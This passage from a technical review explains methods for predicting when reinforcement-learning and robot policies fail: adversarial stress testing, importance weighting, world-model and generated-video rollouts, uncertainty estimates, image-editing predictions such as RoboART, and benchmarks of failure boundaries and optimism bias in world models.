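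They tested the method on Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses ice with holes in it and moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time, otherwise sliding to one side. To score a hostile scenario, they ran 10,000 ordinary rollouts from the same state and computed the share that turned out no worse than the scenario. On a four-by-four map, the hostile and favourable scenarios both scored 1 from all seven states tested. On an eight-by-eight map, the hostile scenarios averaged 0.83 and the favourable ones 0.82 over 20 states. In a second task, where four drones try to cover an area in the wind without crashing, the averages were 0.94 for hostile scenarios and 0.92 for favourable ones over 30 starting arrangements.

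A score of 1 is stronger evidence on the ice than in the wind. Five steps on the ice can produce at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences of slides, all equally likely, so 10,000 rollouts will almost certainly include the worst one. If the wind pushes each of four drones separately in one of four directions, six steps can produce up to 4²⁴ sequences, or about 280 trillion, so the worst one may be far worse than anything in the sample.

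The hostile environment can also provide evidence that a policy is safe. On a seven-by-seven map designed so that a good policy could avoid every hole, the hostile environment never pushed the trained agent into one. On a larger or more complicated map, the same result could also mean that the hostile environment had not learned well. Saulières and colleagues warn that its quality is lower for states the policy seldom visits.

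### How often a failure will happen in use

A worst case may be very unlikely. On the eight-by-eight map, the hostile environment needed three steps to push the agent from one state into a hole. If each step required one particular slide, that sequence has a probability of (1/3)³, or about 4%. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure path, but the probability of that path can be far lower than the total probability of failure. A system might have one failure path with a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others with a probability of one in ten million each. Together, the others are 1,000 times as likely as the first.

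The share of failures during a search also does not estimate the failure rate in use, because the search deliberately returns to bad conditions. Suppose the robot that fails 80% of the time in dim light on a wet floor meets this combination in 0.1% of deployments and fails in 2% of the others. Its overall failure rate in use is about 2.08%, of which the combination contributes 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008, or 0.08 percentage points. If a search spends half of its 1,000 rollouts on the combination, about 410 rollouts will fail, a rate of 41%.

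Importance weighting corrects for this. Let p(e) be the probability of environment e in use and q(e) its probability in the search. The failure rate in use is

Σ p(e) · P(failure | e) = Σ q(e) · [p(e)/q(e)] · P(failure | e)

The right-hand side is an average over the search's own rollouts, with each failure multiplied by the weight p(e)/q(e):

| | Rollouts | Failures | p | q | Weight p/q | Weighted failures |
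|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim and wet | 500 | 400 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| Everything else | 500 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 19.98 |

The weighted failures add up to 20.78, and dividing by 1,000 rollouts gives 2.08%, the correct rate. The search still measures the combination's failure rate better than ordinary testing does. The combination would come up about once in 1,000 ordinary rollouts, far too rarely to learn that it causes failure 80% of the time. The 500 rollouts in the search give that rate to within about 3.5 percentage points.

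The correction requires a known q that is above zero for every environment where failures can happen in use. A tester like RoboMD's outputs a probability for each listed variation, so a program could record q as the tester learns. In an evolutionary search like REACT, q depends on everything the search has kept or discarded, so it has no simple formula. Even random starting positions may not be equally likely. Altmann and colleagues found that encoding nine grid positions in four bits, which allow 16 codes, made some positions twice as likely as others, so they recommend six bits.

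Long sequences of disturbances are also a problem because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights at each step. If every step has a weight of 0.9, a sequence of 200 steps has a weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A few rollouts with much larger weights can then determine the whole estimate.

A search can also exaggerate the conditional rate by selecting conditions where the robot failed often by chance. Suppose it tries 1,000 conditions five times each, and the robot's true failure rate is 30% in all of them. The chance of five failures in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so two or three conditions will appear to cause failure every time. Running those conditions again with new random seeds would expose the mistake. The search can't provide the value of p, however many rollouts it uses, so someone has to estimate it from records of where the robot operates.

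## Rollouts in a learned model of the environment

Searching for conditions takes many rollouts, and on a real robot every one takes time and may break something. A world model can supply imagined rollouts much more cheaply. The procedure has six steps:

1. Record transitions from the real environment. Each consists of a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. Train a network on the transitions to predict the probabilities of the next state, p̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).
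3. Fix the policy.
4. Choose a starting state.
5. Run the policy in the model until the episode ends, drawing each next state at random from the prediction.
6. Label the outcomes of many such rollouts and look for conditions, just as with real recordings.

The random draw in step 5 keeps unlikely events in the data. If an adversary turns left 10% of the time, a program that always took the most likely next state would never show what happens after a left turn.

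For step 4, Acharya and colleagues list three options for the starting states. Random states cover a wide range of situations. States set by hand or observed in the real environment allow many rollouts from a single situation, which shows how much the outcome depends on chance.

Setting the starting state by hand is an intervention only within the model. If dim light and pallets always occurred together in the recordings, the model has no data on dim light with a clear aisle. An analyst can still start an imagined rollout from that state, but the model's prediction will be an extrapolation and may be wrong.

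### Trees grown from imagined data

Acharya and colleagues tried the procedure on their grid game. Their world model takes the positions of the agent and the adversary, together with the agent's action, and gives each square a probability of being the next position of each. It leaves out the fuel pods and the goal, which never move. The researchers started the imagined rollouts from random states, grew the same two kinds of decision tree as before, and tested all the trees on the same real data:

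| Tree | Grown from | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Real data | 86.92% | 65.86% |
| Outcome | Imagined data | 85.91% | 63.07% |
| Strategy | Real data | 78.36% | 43.62% |
| Strategy | Imagined data | 75.52% | 37.76% |

The trees grown from imagined data did almost as well as those grown from real data, although the strategy tree lost six points of balanced accuracy, so it did worse on the rarer strategies. Like the outcome tree grown from real data, the one grown from imagined data was weak on the rarer outcome, getting at most about 40% of those cases right by the same arithmetic as before.

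The real and imagined strategy trees ranked the conditions differently. Acharya and colleagues suggest that this reveals differences between the environment and the model, but it could also be chance. Many of the 132 features overlap, and when two tests separate the data almost equally well, a small change in the data can determine which one goes at the top of the tree. Growing two trees from separate samples of real data would show how much the ranking varies by chance, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

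An operator could use either tree to predict the behaviour, because the ranking hardly matters for prediction. But people naturally read the test at the top of a tree as the main reason for the behaviour, so the ranking matters a lot when the tree is used as an explanation. Two trees can have similar accuracy and imply different reasons, so good accuracy on real data doesn't confirm the reasons.

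The agent in this experiment chose its actions by planning with the world model. At every step it simulated possible sequences of actions and took the first action of the best one. The same model also determined what happened in the imagined rollouts. If the model wrongly predicts that the adversary is slow to turn, the planner will pick routes that rely on this, and those routes will work in the imagined rollouts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation. It could make imagined success rates too high in the situations where the model is wrong.

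### Forecasting a whole trajectory

The same group later built a model for longer forecasts. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) forecasts an entire trajectory from one real observation of the starting state. They trained the model on random actions, so it isn't specific to one task or policy. They used a separate model for planning, which removes one source of model exploitation.

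The forecasting model is a recurrent variational autoencoder. "Recurrent" means that it carries a memory of earlier steps. At each step it also draws some random hidden numbers, z, and combines them with the memory to produce the next state. Different draws lead to different futures, such as one where a robot arm hits a ball and one where it misses. Training minimises this quantity, added up over all time steps:

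−E[log p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀…sₜ, a₀…aₜ, zₜ)] + β · KL[q(zₜ | s₀…sₜ, a₀…aₜ) ‖ p(zₜ)]

The first term is large when the model gives a low probability to the actual next state. In the second term, q is the distribution of z that a helper network infers during training, and p(zₜ) is the fixed distribution that supplies z during forecasting. KL measures how far apart these distributions are. Keeping them close lets the model use what it learned with the helper network when forecasting without it. The weight β rises from 0 to above 1 during training, which helps prevent one term from dominating the other.

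The researchers compared this model with two others. One was a recurrent network that made no random draws, so it always gave the same forecast from the same start. The other had no memory and predicted a normal distribution over the next state at each step.

The experiments used two tasks, CartPole and Pusher. In Pusher, a two-jointed arm pushes a ball to a target. The noisy versions of the tasks added random disturbances to the actions. In a third version of Pusher, the arm's strength varied between 50% and 100%, and none of the models received the strength as an input. The table gives Brier scores, which are averages of (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

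| Task | Recurrent autoencoder | No memory | No randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noisy | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The recurrent autoencoder was best throughout. On noisy CartPole, the other two models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Memory probably helps with the arm's hidden strength because it keeps each imagined rollout consistent. An arm that is weak at the start of a rollout should still be weak at the end. A model without memory can in effect draw a new strength at every step, so weak and strong steps average out.

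The same forecasts can also be used to estimate other probabilities. From one starting position, 100 imagined rollouts gave an 83% chance that the ball would reach the target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that it would go faster than 0.8 metres per second. Because these probabilities apply only to that start, finding a condition would mean repeating the forecast from many starts and comparing the results, which the researchers leave to future work.

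### Randomness and ignorance

A forecast of 50% success can mean that success and failure are in fact equally likely, or that the model has too little data to tell. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, and more data reduces only the second.

A common way to separate them is to train several models on the same data, starting from different random weights. Where data are plentiful the models should agree, and where data are scarce they are more likely to differ. With H for entropy, in bits:

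- total uncertainty = H(average of the models' predictions)
- randomness = average of H(each model's prediction)
- ignorance = total uncertainty − randomness

If ten models all predict a 50% chance of success, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it due to randomness. If five predict certain success and five predict certain failure, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is due to ignorance, because each individual prediction is certain.

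Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, applied these formulas to an ensemble of recurrent autoencoders on Pusher:

| Environment | Randomness (bits) | Ignorance (bits) | Forecast success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Noisy | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| Starts outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

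As expected, estimated randomness is highest in the noisy environment and estimated ignorance is highest for unfamiliar starts. But the two aren't cleanly separated, since the randomness estimate is 0.129 bits in the deterministic environment, which has no randomness. The 84.3% forecast most needs checking with real trials, but the paper doesn't report how often the robot actually succeeded.

Work on classifiers suggests caution. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that such an ensemble captures only the uncertainty due to randomness in training, and not how the predictions would change with a different sample of data. In their tests, the uncertainty from training was the larger of the two. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested twelve methods, including ensembles, that estimate both randomness and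 ignorance for image classifiers. On a large set of photographs, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method, so they mostly rose and fell together. Models can also agree and all be wrong, for example if none of their training data came from wet floors and they all predict that a wet floor is like a dry one.

A model with too little data makes errors during training, and an autoencoder that learns to reproduce the spread of the data may also treat those errors as randomness in the environment. To avoid this, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, first train an ensemble. They then pick one of its models at random, subtract its forecast from the recorded trajectory, and train an autoencoder on the difference. The final forecast is the sum of the two models' outputs.

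On a noisy version of Pusher, this lowered the Brier score from 0.391 to 0.072, and from 0.439 to 0.061 with a tenth of the data. For a simulated drone with a payload of unknown mass, the score fell from 0.272 to 0.190, and from 0.327 to 0.245 with less data. The difference the autoencoder trains on contains the first model's errors as well as the noise, so part of the gain may come from correcting those errors. The baseline's poor score is also puzzling, because it has the same design as the 2022 forecasting model, which scored 0.119 on noisy Pusher, yet here it did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The two papers used different starting conditions and success criteria, and the forecasts may be quite sensitive to them.

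### How errors build up

An estimate from imagined rollouts can be wrong because there were too few rollouts or because the model is wrong. With 100 rollouts and an 80% success rate, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. With 10,000 rollouts it is 0.4 points.

Running more rollouts doesn't reduce the model's errors. If each step has a 1% chance of an error, the share of 100-step rollouts with no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If any error could change the outcome, the other 63% would be unreliable, however many rollouts were run. Keeping 90% of rollouts free of errors would require reducing the error rate to about 0.1% per step or shortening the rollouts to ten steps.

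The 37% is a pessimistic guide, because many errors are harmless. A robot that the model places a centimetre too far to the left may still reach its shelf. What matters is whether the error then grows. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and each step multiplies the existing error by at most L. After H steps the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

With ε = 1 millimetre and L = 1.05, this comes to 3.3 centimetres after 20 steps and 2.6 metres after 100. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 1 centimetre.

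Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks to predict simple systems whose stability they could adjust. The prediction error soon levelled off in stable systems but grew too fast to plot in unstable ones. The system's dynamics affected the error more than the network's design did. However, they warn that by the time errors level off, the predictions are usually already useless for control.

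A model's accuracy over a few steps is a poor predictor of its accuracy over many. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares two models of a four-legged robot. Both predicted the joint angles to within about 0.03 radians for 32 steps, the longest rollout used in their training. By step 96, in one model's predictions, the robot had collapsed, while the other model's error was still only about 0.08 radians at step 160.

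Keeping rollouts short and starting them from recorded real states limits the effect of model errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this as a standard precaution when training policies on imagined data. Short rollouts are less useful for finding the conditions that lead to a behaviour, since a ten-step rollout can't reveal a failure that takes 100 steps to develop. One alternative is the method in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), which makes a forecast before the task starts and a new one whenever events differ enough from the prediction.

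Errors that are equally common everywhere may leave the comparison between conditions roughly intact, because they affect the dim rollouts as much as the bright ones. Errors concentrated in certain situations are more misleading. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports many of these. In a navigation task called TwoRooms, moving only the agent's starting point raised the error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels. In PushT, where an agent pushes a block to a goal, the researchers searched for the starting conditions with the worst predictions and then tested neighbouring ones. The error score was 1.25 near the worst starts and 0.61 near average ones.

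A decision tree grown from such rollouts could list one of these starting points as a condition for the policy's failure even though only the model fails there. Running more imagined rollouts would make the false condition look more certain. A learned model can also miss real failures. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful robot demonstrations until they failed, and found that released world models often still predicted success.

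The remedy is to confirm the most important conditions with real rollouts, and this may not take many. If the model predicts failure in 60% of dim episodes and 10% of bright ones, 50 real rollouts of each would measure the difference to within about 16 percentage points, enough to confirm a 50-point gap.

### What would have happened, and what should have been different

After a real failure, an engineer may want to know what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Rerunning the world model with another action only partly answers this, because the model averages over all the disturbances that could have occurred, including ones that didn't occur in the real episode. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proposes using the recorded outcome to correct the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a boat heading east will travel 10 metres east, but a current slows it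 and it travels only 7. If the model predicts 10 metres north for a northern heading, the corrected prediction is 10 metres north and 3 metres west, because the same current would have pushed the boat west. The correction assumes that the disturbance has about the same effect whichever action the agent takes.

Someone who can't retrain the agent may find it more useful to ask what the world should have been like for the agent to do what they wanted. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) answer this question with a reverse world model. They started with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a world model from images and trains its policy inside that model. They then trained a second model on the same recordings in reverse order, to predict the previous state from the next state and the action between them.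 The user names the action they expected, DreamerV3's world model predicts the state it would have led to, and the reverse model produces a picture of the state that should have come before the action.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the reverse model learns is proportional to three factors:

P(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ) ∝ P(sₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The three factors are how common the state was in training, how often the agent took the action there, and how likely the action was to lead to the next state. The second factor connects the picture to the policy. But a very common state can score highly even if the agent seldom took the action in it, so the picture may not show a state in which the agent would do what the user wanted.

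Singh and colleagues tested the pictures with 70 people recruited online, who watched videos of agents trying to make coffee in a game with odd recipes, using ingredients such as lava. The researchers had trained four agents, each in a layout that never changed, and deliberately made them brittle. They then changed something in each layout so that the agent failed or worked inefficiently. Along with the video, all participants saw four snapshots, one from the moment the agent went off course. A randomly chosen 37 participants also saw, next to each snapshot, a picture of what the agent had predicted. To explain what had changed, participants picked one of four objects and one of four phrases, so a guess had a 6% chance of being right.

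| Change | Correct with pictures | Correct without | Minutes with | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% | 4.37 | 3.80 |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% | 3.27 | 3.75 |
| Needed object obstructed | 62% | 27% | 3.65 | 4.02 |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% | 2.91 | 3.16 |
| All | 65% | 27% | 3.55 | 3.68 |

The differences in accuracy were statistically significant for all four changes (p < 0.006), while the differences in time were not. The group with pictures also reported more satisfaction with the explanations (p ≈ 0.004), more trust in the agent (p ≈ 0.03) and less mental effort (p ≈ 0.0001).

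The pictures clearly helped, but the comparison group was at a disadvantage because it never saw the original layout. Each agent had trained in a single fixed layout, so the reverse model's pictures would mostly show that layout, and the group that saw them could spot the change by comparing two images. An ordinary screenshot of the original layout might have helped just as much. Giving one to the comparison group would have been a better test of whether the reverse model adds anything.

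People did worst when the missing object was one the recipe didn't need. Even with the pictures, 73% of participants got this case wrong. An explanation would be most valuable here, because the agent had come to depend on something irrelevant to its task, and nobody would guess that from the recipe. Singh and colleagues also hope that such pictures will help people change an agent's behaviour by rearranging its surroundings. To test this, researchers would need to set up the scene in the picture and check whether the agent then takes the action the user wanted.

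## Predicting robot failures from edited images and generated video

A robot that works from camera images can fail because of things that grid games don't contain, such as a new tablecloth or a person standing by the table. Setting up each of these by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to predict failures from edited images and generated video. An image editor can add the tablecloth to a photograph in seconds, and a video model can generate what the cameras would show as the robot moves.

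Most of the policies in this work learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The methods should also work on policies trained with reinforcement learning, because they only feed images to a policy and read its actions or activations. The error rates may differ, however, because a policy that explored during training has seen many states that ended badly, and an image familiar to it can still lead to failure.

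### Editing photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, built a system called RoboART that predicts how a change in the surroundings will affect a policy. RoboMD needed rollouts under changed conditions, but RoboART needs only ordinary camera images and the policy's usual success rate. It has five steps:

1. Choose one environment factor, such as blue lighting, and describe the change in words to an image editor (Imagen 3).
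2. Make four edited versions of each image. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picks the best one, or rejects all four if none shows the change properly.
3. Feed the edited image to the policy and record its embedding, which is a list of numbers from inside the network.
4. Measure how far this embedding is from the embeddings of normal images.
5. Call the image an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of anomalies.

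The distance between embeddings u and v is 1 − u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. An image's score is its average distance to the five or ten nearest normal images.

RoboART sets the threshold using the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions. Suppose the policy succeeds 65% of the time and there are 100 normal images that it did not train on. The threshold is then the 66th-lowest score, so 34 of the 100 images count as anomalies, which roughly matches the 35% failure rate. If 80 of 100 images with blue lighting score above the threshold, the predicted success rate in blue light is 20%.

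This makes the number of anomalies match the number of failures in ordinary conditions, but the 34 anomalous images may not be the ones on which the policy fails, since a gripper can also slip in an ordinary scene. The method relies on unfamiliar images and failures increasing together as the surroundings change, which only real trials can test.

Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 such trials. Their robot arm had learned to grasp objects from over 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and a pink table. They tested two policies, each with a success rate of about 65% in ordinary conditions. One was a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and the other combined a diffusion policy with a conventional motion planner. The twelve changes were three colours of light, three table colours, four added objects, a person close to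 the table and a different table height. They tested each policy at least 20 times under each change.

| | Policy with planner | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. This is surprising because the demonstrations included objects in many positions but nobody standing so close. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more.

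Majumdar and colleagues say that noise in success rates measured over about 20 trials would produce an average error of roughly 0.19. This seems to overestimate the noise, because even if the true rate were 50%, where noise is greatest, a perfect prediction would miss the measured rate by only about 0.09 on average. Noise could explain most of the 0.10 error for the policy with a planner, but not the 0.19 error.

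The lower half of the table shows that the errors did not shrink when photographs of the real changes replaced the edited images. There were only about 20 real images for each change, compared with 100 edited ones, and this added noise. Still, the result gives no sign that unrealistic editing was the main problem. The link between unfamiliarity and failure is probably a larger source of error.

When the image-editing program changes the lighting, it leaves the shadows as they were. It also edits the overhead and wrist camera images separately, so an added object can have a different shape in each view. RoboART can't detect the effect of a change that cameras don't show, such as a heavier object, and it uses only the first image of an episode, before the robot could have run into difficulty.

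RoboART can also miss failures because it uses the policy's own embedding. If a policy ignores part of the scene, editing that part will hardly change the embedding, so RoboART will predict no loss of performance. That prediction is right if the part is irrelevant to the task, as wallpaper is, but wrong if the task depends on it. The CoinRun agent discussed earlier, for example, may never have represented the coin it was supposed to reach.

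### Choosing which data to collect

A list of bad conditions can guide further training. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations under each of the three changes predicted to be worst for the policy with a planner (blue light, a blue table and the new table height), which took roughly an hour per change. They then trained the policy further on a mixture of old and new data. Its success rate became two to seven times as high under these changes, and two to five times as high with other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no demonstrations.

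Multiples like these are easier to reach from a low starting point, since a rise from 2% to 14% is sevenfold, just like a rise from 10% to 70%. The comparison was with the original policy, not with one given the same amount of new data from other conditions, so the experiment shows that the extra data helped, but not how much of the benefit came from choosing the conditions with RoboART.

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, compared ways of making that choice, again with policies that learn by imitation. Collecting all the new demonstrations for the factor with the lowest success rate, the obvious strategy, may not improve the policy most. If a policy fails in blue light because the camera can't distinguish the objects, more demonstrations in that light would achieve little, while a few with a different table height might completely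 fix a smaller problem.

Their method estimates how much each factor's data helps. It removes the demonstrations for a factor from the training set, adds them back in stages, and trains a policy at each stage. It then fits the curve

success rate = 1 − a · Nᵇ, with b below 0

where N is the total number of demonstrations, and extends the curve to predict the benefit of collecting more. The budget goes to the factor with the largest predicted gain. In these experiments they grouped the factors in pairs to save computation. The table gives average success rates over five simulated tasks:

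| How the new demonstrations were chosen | 20 new demonstrations | 100 new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for every factor | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| All for the factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| By the fitted curves | 54.9% | 66.9% |

Choosing the worst factor was about three points better than spreading the data evenly, and using the curves added another four to eight points. The worst-factor strategy was also erratic. In one task with 100 new demonstrations, it reached 62.5%, compared with 78.5% for an even spread. Finding where a policy fails is therefore only part of deciding how to improve it. Each curve requires training and testing several policies, but Zha and colleagues found that they could replace the tests with a comparison of embeddings, much like RoboART's, and lose little of the benefit.

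For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the equivalent of new demonstrations would be more training episodes in the chosen environments. The regret-based methods used in the cheese maze did this automatically.

### Running a policy inside generated video

A single edited image can't show how a failure unfolds. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) generate video of the whole episode. Their simulator is a world model that predicts camera images. They built it by training Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 further on robot recordings so that it would follow commanded movements. In each rollout, the policy acts for eight seconds on generated images from four camera views, and a person then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

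They tested the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot, using eight versions of a policy trained on demonstrations by human operators. In 80 combinations of scene and instruction similar to the training data, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

To test a new condition, they edit the overhead image of an ordinary scene, and a second version of Veo fills in the other three camera views. They tried four kinds of change:

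- a red, green or blue cloth in the background
- a small soft toy added to the scene
- a large soft toy added to the scene
- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, such as a pink brush

They then built the same scenes in reality. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would harm performance the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar objects the most. The results of the real trials largely matched this ranking. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though the predicted rates were again too low.

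They also report a mean maximum rank violation of 0.06. For each condition, one finds the largest difference in real success rate between it and any other condition that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The score is the average of these differences, so mistakes between conditions with nearly equal real success rates add little to it. With four conditions, a score of 0.06 could mean that the simulator reversed one pair whose real success rates differed by 12 percentage points. Each condition in that pair would contribute 0.12, and the other two would contribute 0.

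With only four conditions, a correlation of 0.86 or more would occur about 7% of the time even if the predictions were unrelated to the real results, assuming normally distributed values. The evidence for the simulator is stronger because the evaluation also included a comparison of five policies under each kind of change. The simulator's predictions tracked the real results well for the cloth and the toys. They were less useful for unfamiliar objects, where every policy did badly and there was little difference between policies to predict.

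The videos also showed how the policy failed, which a success rate alone wouldn't have revealed. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana in the scene instead. Many of its failures with unfamiliar objects were of this kind, which suggests that the policy's main problem was following the instruction rather than grasping the object.

The simulator can also test situations that would be dangerous to stage. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes containing a hazard, and used a language model to keep only those where neither the picture nor the instruction alone identified the safe action. In one, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and the simulated robot touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. They rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. They present these as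 examples and give no rate, so the tests show that the simulator can find real hazards but not how many it misses or wrongly predicts.

Other work supports the use of generated video for comparing policies. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but still help to rank policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each evaluated on the same 90 sessions. That test was probably easier than Choromanski and colleagues', because the video model received each session's full sequence of policy actions, apparently recorded on the real robot. The policy therefore never had to react to generated images.

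### Small changes near a failure boundary

An operator often needs to know at what point a robot starts to fail, not just that unfamiliar objects are harder. For example, a robot might pick up a cup reliably when the cup is 20 centimetres from its usual place but never when it is 24 centimetres away. A pair of nearby conditions with a sharp drop in success rate between them is called a failure boundary. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models could reproduce these boundaries.

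They looked for boundaries in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator of a two-armed robot. Starting from a scene where the policy succeeded, they changed the position, orientation or size of one object in steps, such as 4 centimetres or 20 degrees, and ran the policy ten times at each step. They kept 60 pairs of neighbouring steps, 20 for each type of change, where the success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. Some of those differences would have been due to chance, so after fixing the list of pairs they measured the success rates again with ten new runs at every step. They then ran the same policy ten times at each step inside each world model.

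The table shows how often each world model correctly predicted which of the two conditions had the higher success rate:

| World model | Position | Orientation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2World | 68.5% | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| BWM | 68.5% | 25.6% | 36.4% |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 58.3% | 32.1% | 39.4% |
| Ctrl-World | 61.1% | 35.9% | 75.8% |
| DreamDojo | 60.2% | 32.1% | 36.4% |
| DW05 | 55.6% | 30.8% | 28.8% |
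| GE-Sim 2.0 | 49.1% | 59.0% | 42.4% |
| RoboTwin itself, run again | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The best results, 68.5% for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size, are much lower than the simulator's agreement with itself. They may also overstate the models' accuracy, because each is the best of seven and is based on only 20 pairs. With so few pairs, an accuracy of 59% has a margin of error of about 22 points. A prediction of no difference also counted as wrong, so a result below 50% doesn't mean that a model usually got the direction backwards.

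The models also underestimated changes in success rate. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the predicted difference was smaller than the one measured in RoboTwin. In one task, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. The 420 comparisons aren't independent, since all seven models were tested on the same 60 pairs, but the pattern is probably real.

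Results were worse in LIBERO, a simulator of a single arm, where Zhang and colleagues tested six of the models on another 60 pairs. No model exceeded 17.5% for any type of change, while repeated runs of LIBERO agreed in 85% to 95% of cases. Some of the models underestimated success here. Turning a book from 40 to 50 degrees lowered the actual success rate from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% at both angles and so missed the change.

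Every pair in this test contains a boundary, so the results don't show how often a world model would predict one where none exists. These false boundaries also matter to someone searching for conditions, who would have to run real trials to rule each one out.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the stages at which policies failed. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of episodes and while placing a block in 16%. DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would have tried to improve placing rather than grasping.

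### World models that predict success too often

World models probably miss failures partly because robot recordings contain few of them, since people who collect demonstrations usually keep the successful ones. A model trained on these recordings can learn to predict that a robot reaching for a cup will end up holding it, whatever the gripper does. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this optimism bias in *MiraBench*. They define it as the rate at which the model's video shows success for action sequences that should fail. They measure it by altering successful sequences to make them fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early, while keeping the starting image unchanged.

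They found the bias in all 12 model configurations they tested. Models that generated realistic video could still have it, and larger models were not reliably better at following the commanded actions. The exact rates in their small pilot study are less certain, since the paper gives the rate for one model, Happy Horse, as both 35.7% and 62.1%.

Xu and colleagues, who diagnosed this problem as described earlier, also tried to fix it. They corrupted successful demonstrations to different degrees, ran each altered sequence in a simulator or on a real robot to see whether it failed, and trained existing world models further on the results, including the sequences that still succeeded.

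In the main simulated test, the world model gives each action sequence a value, and a value above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success. Before the repair, the model predicted success for 80% of the failing sequences. Four repaired versions did so for between 30% and 43%. The version with the lowest rate wrongly predicted failure for 38% of the successful sequences, up from 31% before the repair. Its balanced accuracy works out at about 66%, up from 45%, so the repair did more than make the model predict failure more often.

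Another group of tasks shows why the false alarms matter. On these tasks, the repaired model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also wrongly predicted failure for 99.4% of successes. Its balanced accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing. The repair training had included no altered sequences from these tasks.

On a real arm moving a cup, a model fine-tuned only on successes predicted images closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure for 27 of 30 failing sequences. After the repair, it did so for 10. Fewer of the predictions counted as successes when human raters judged them.

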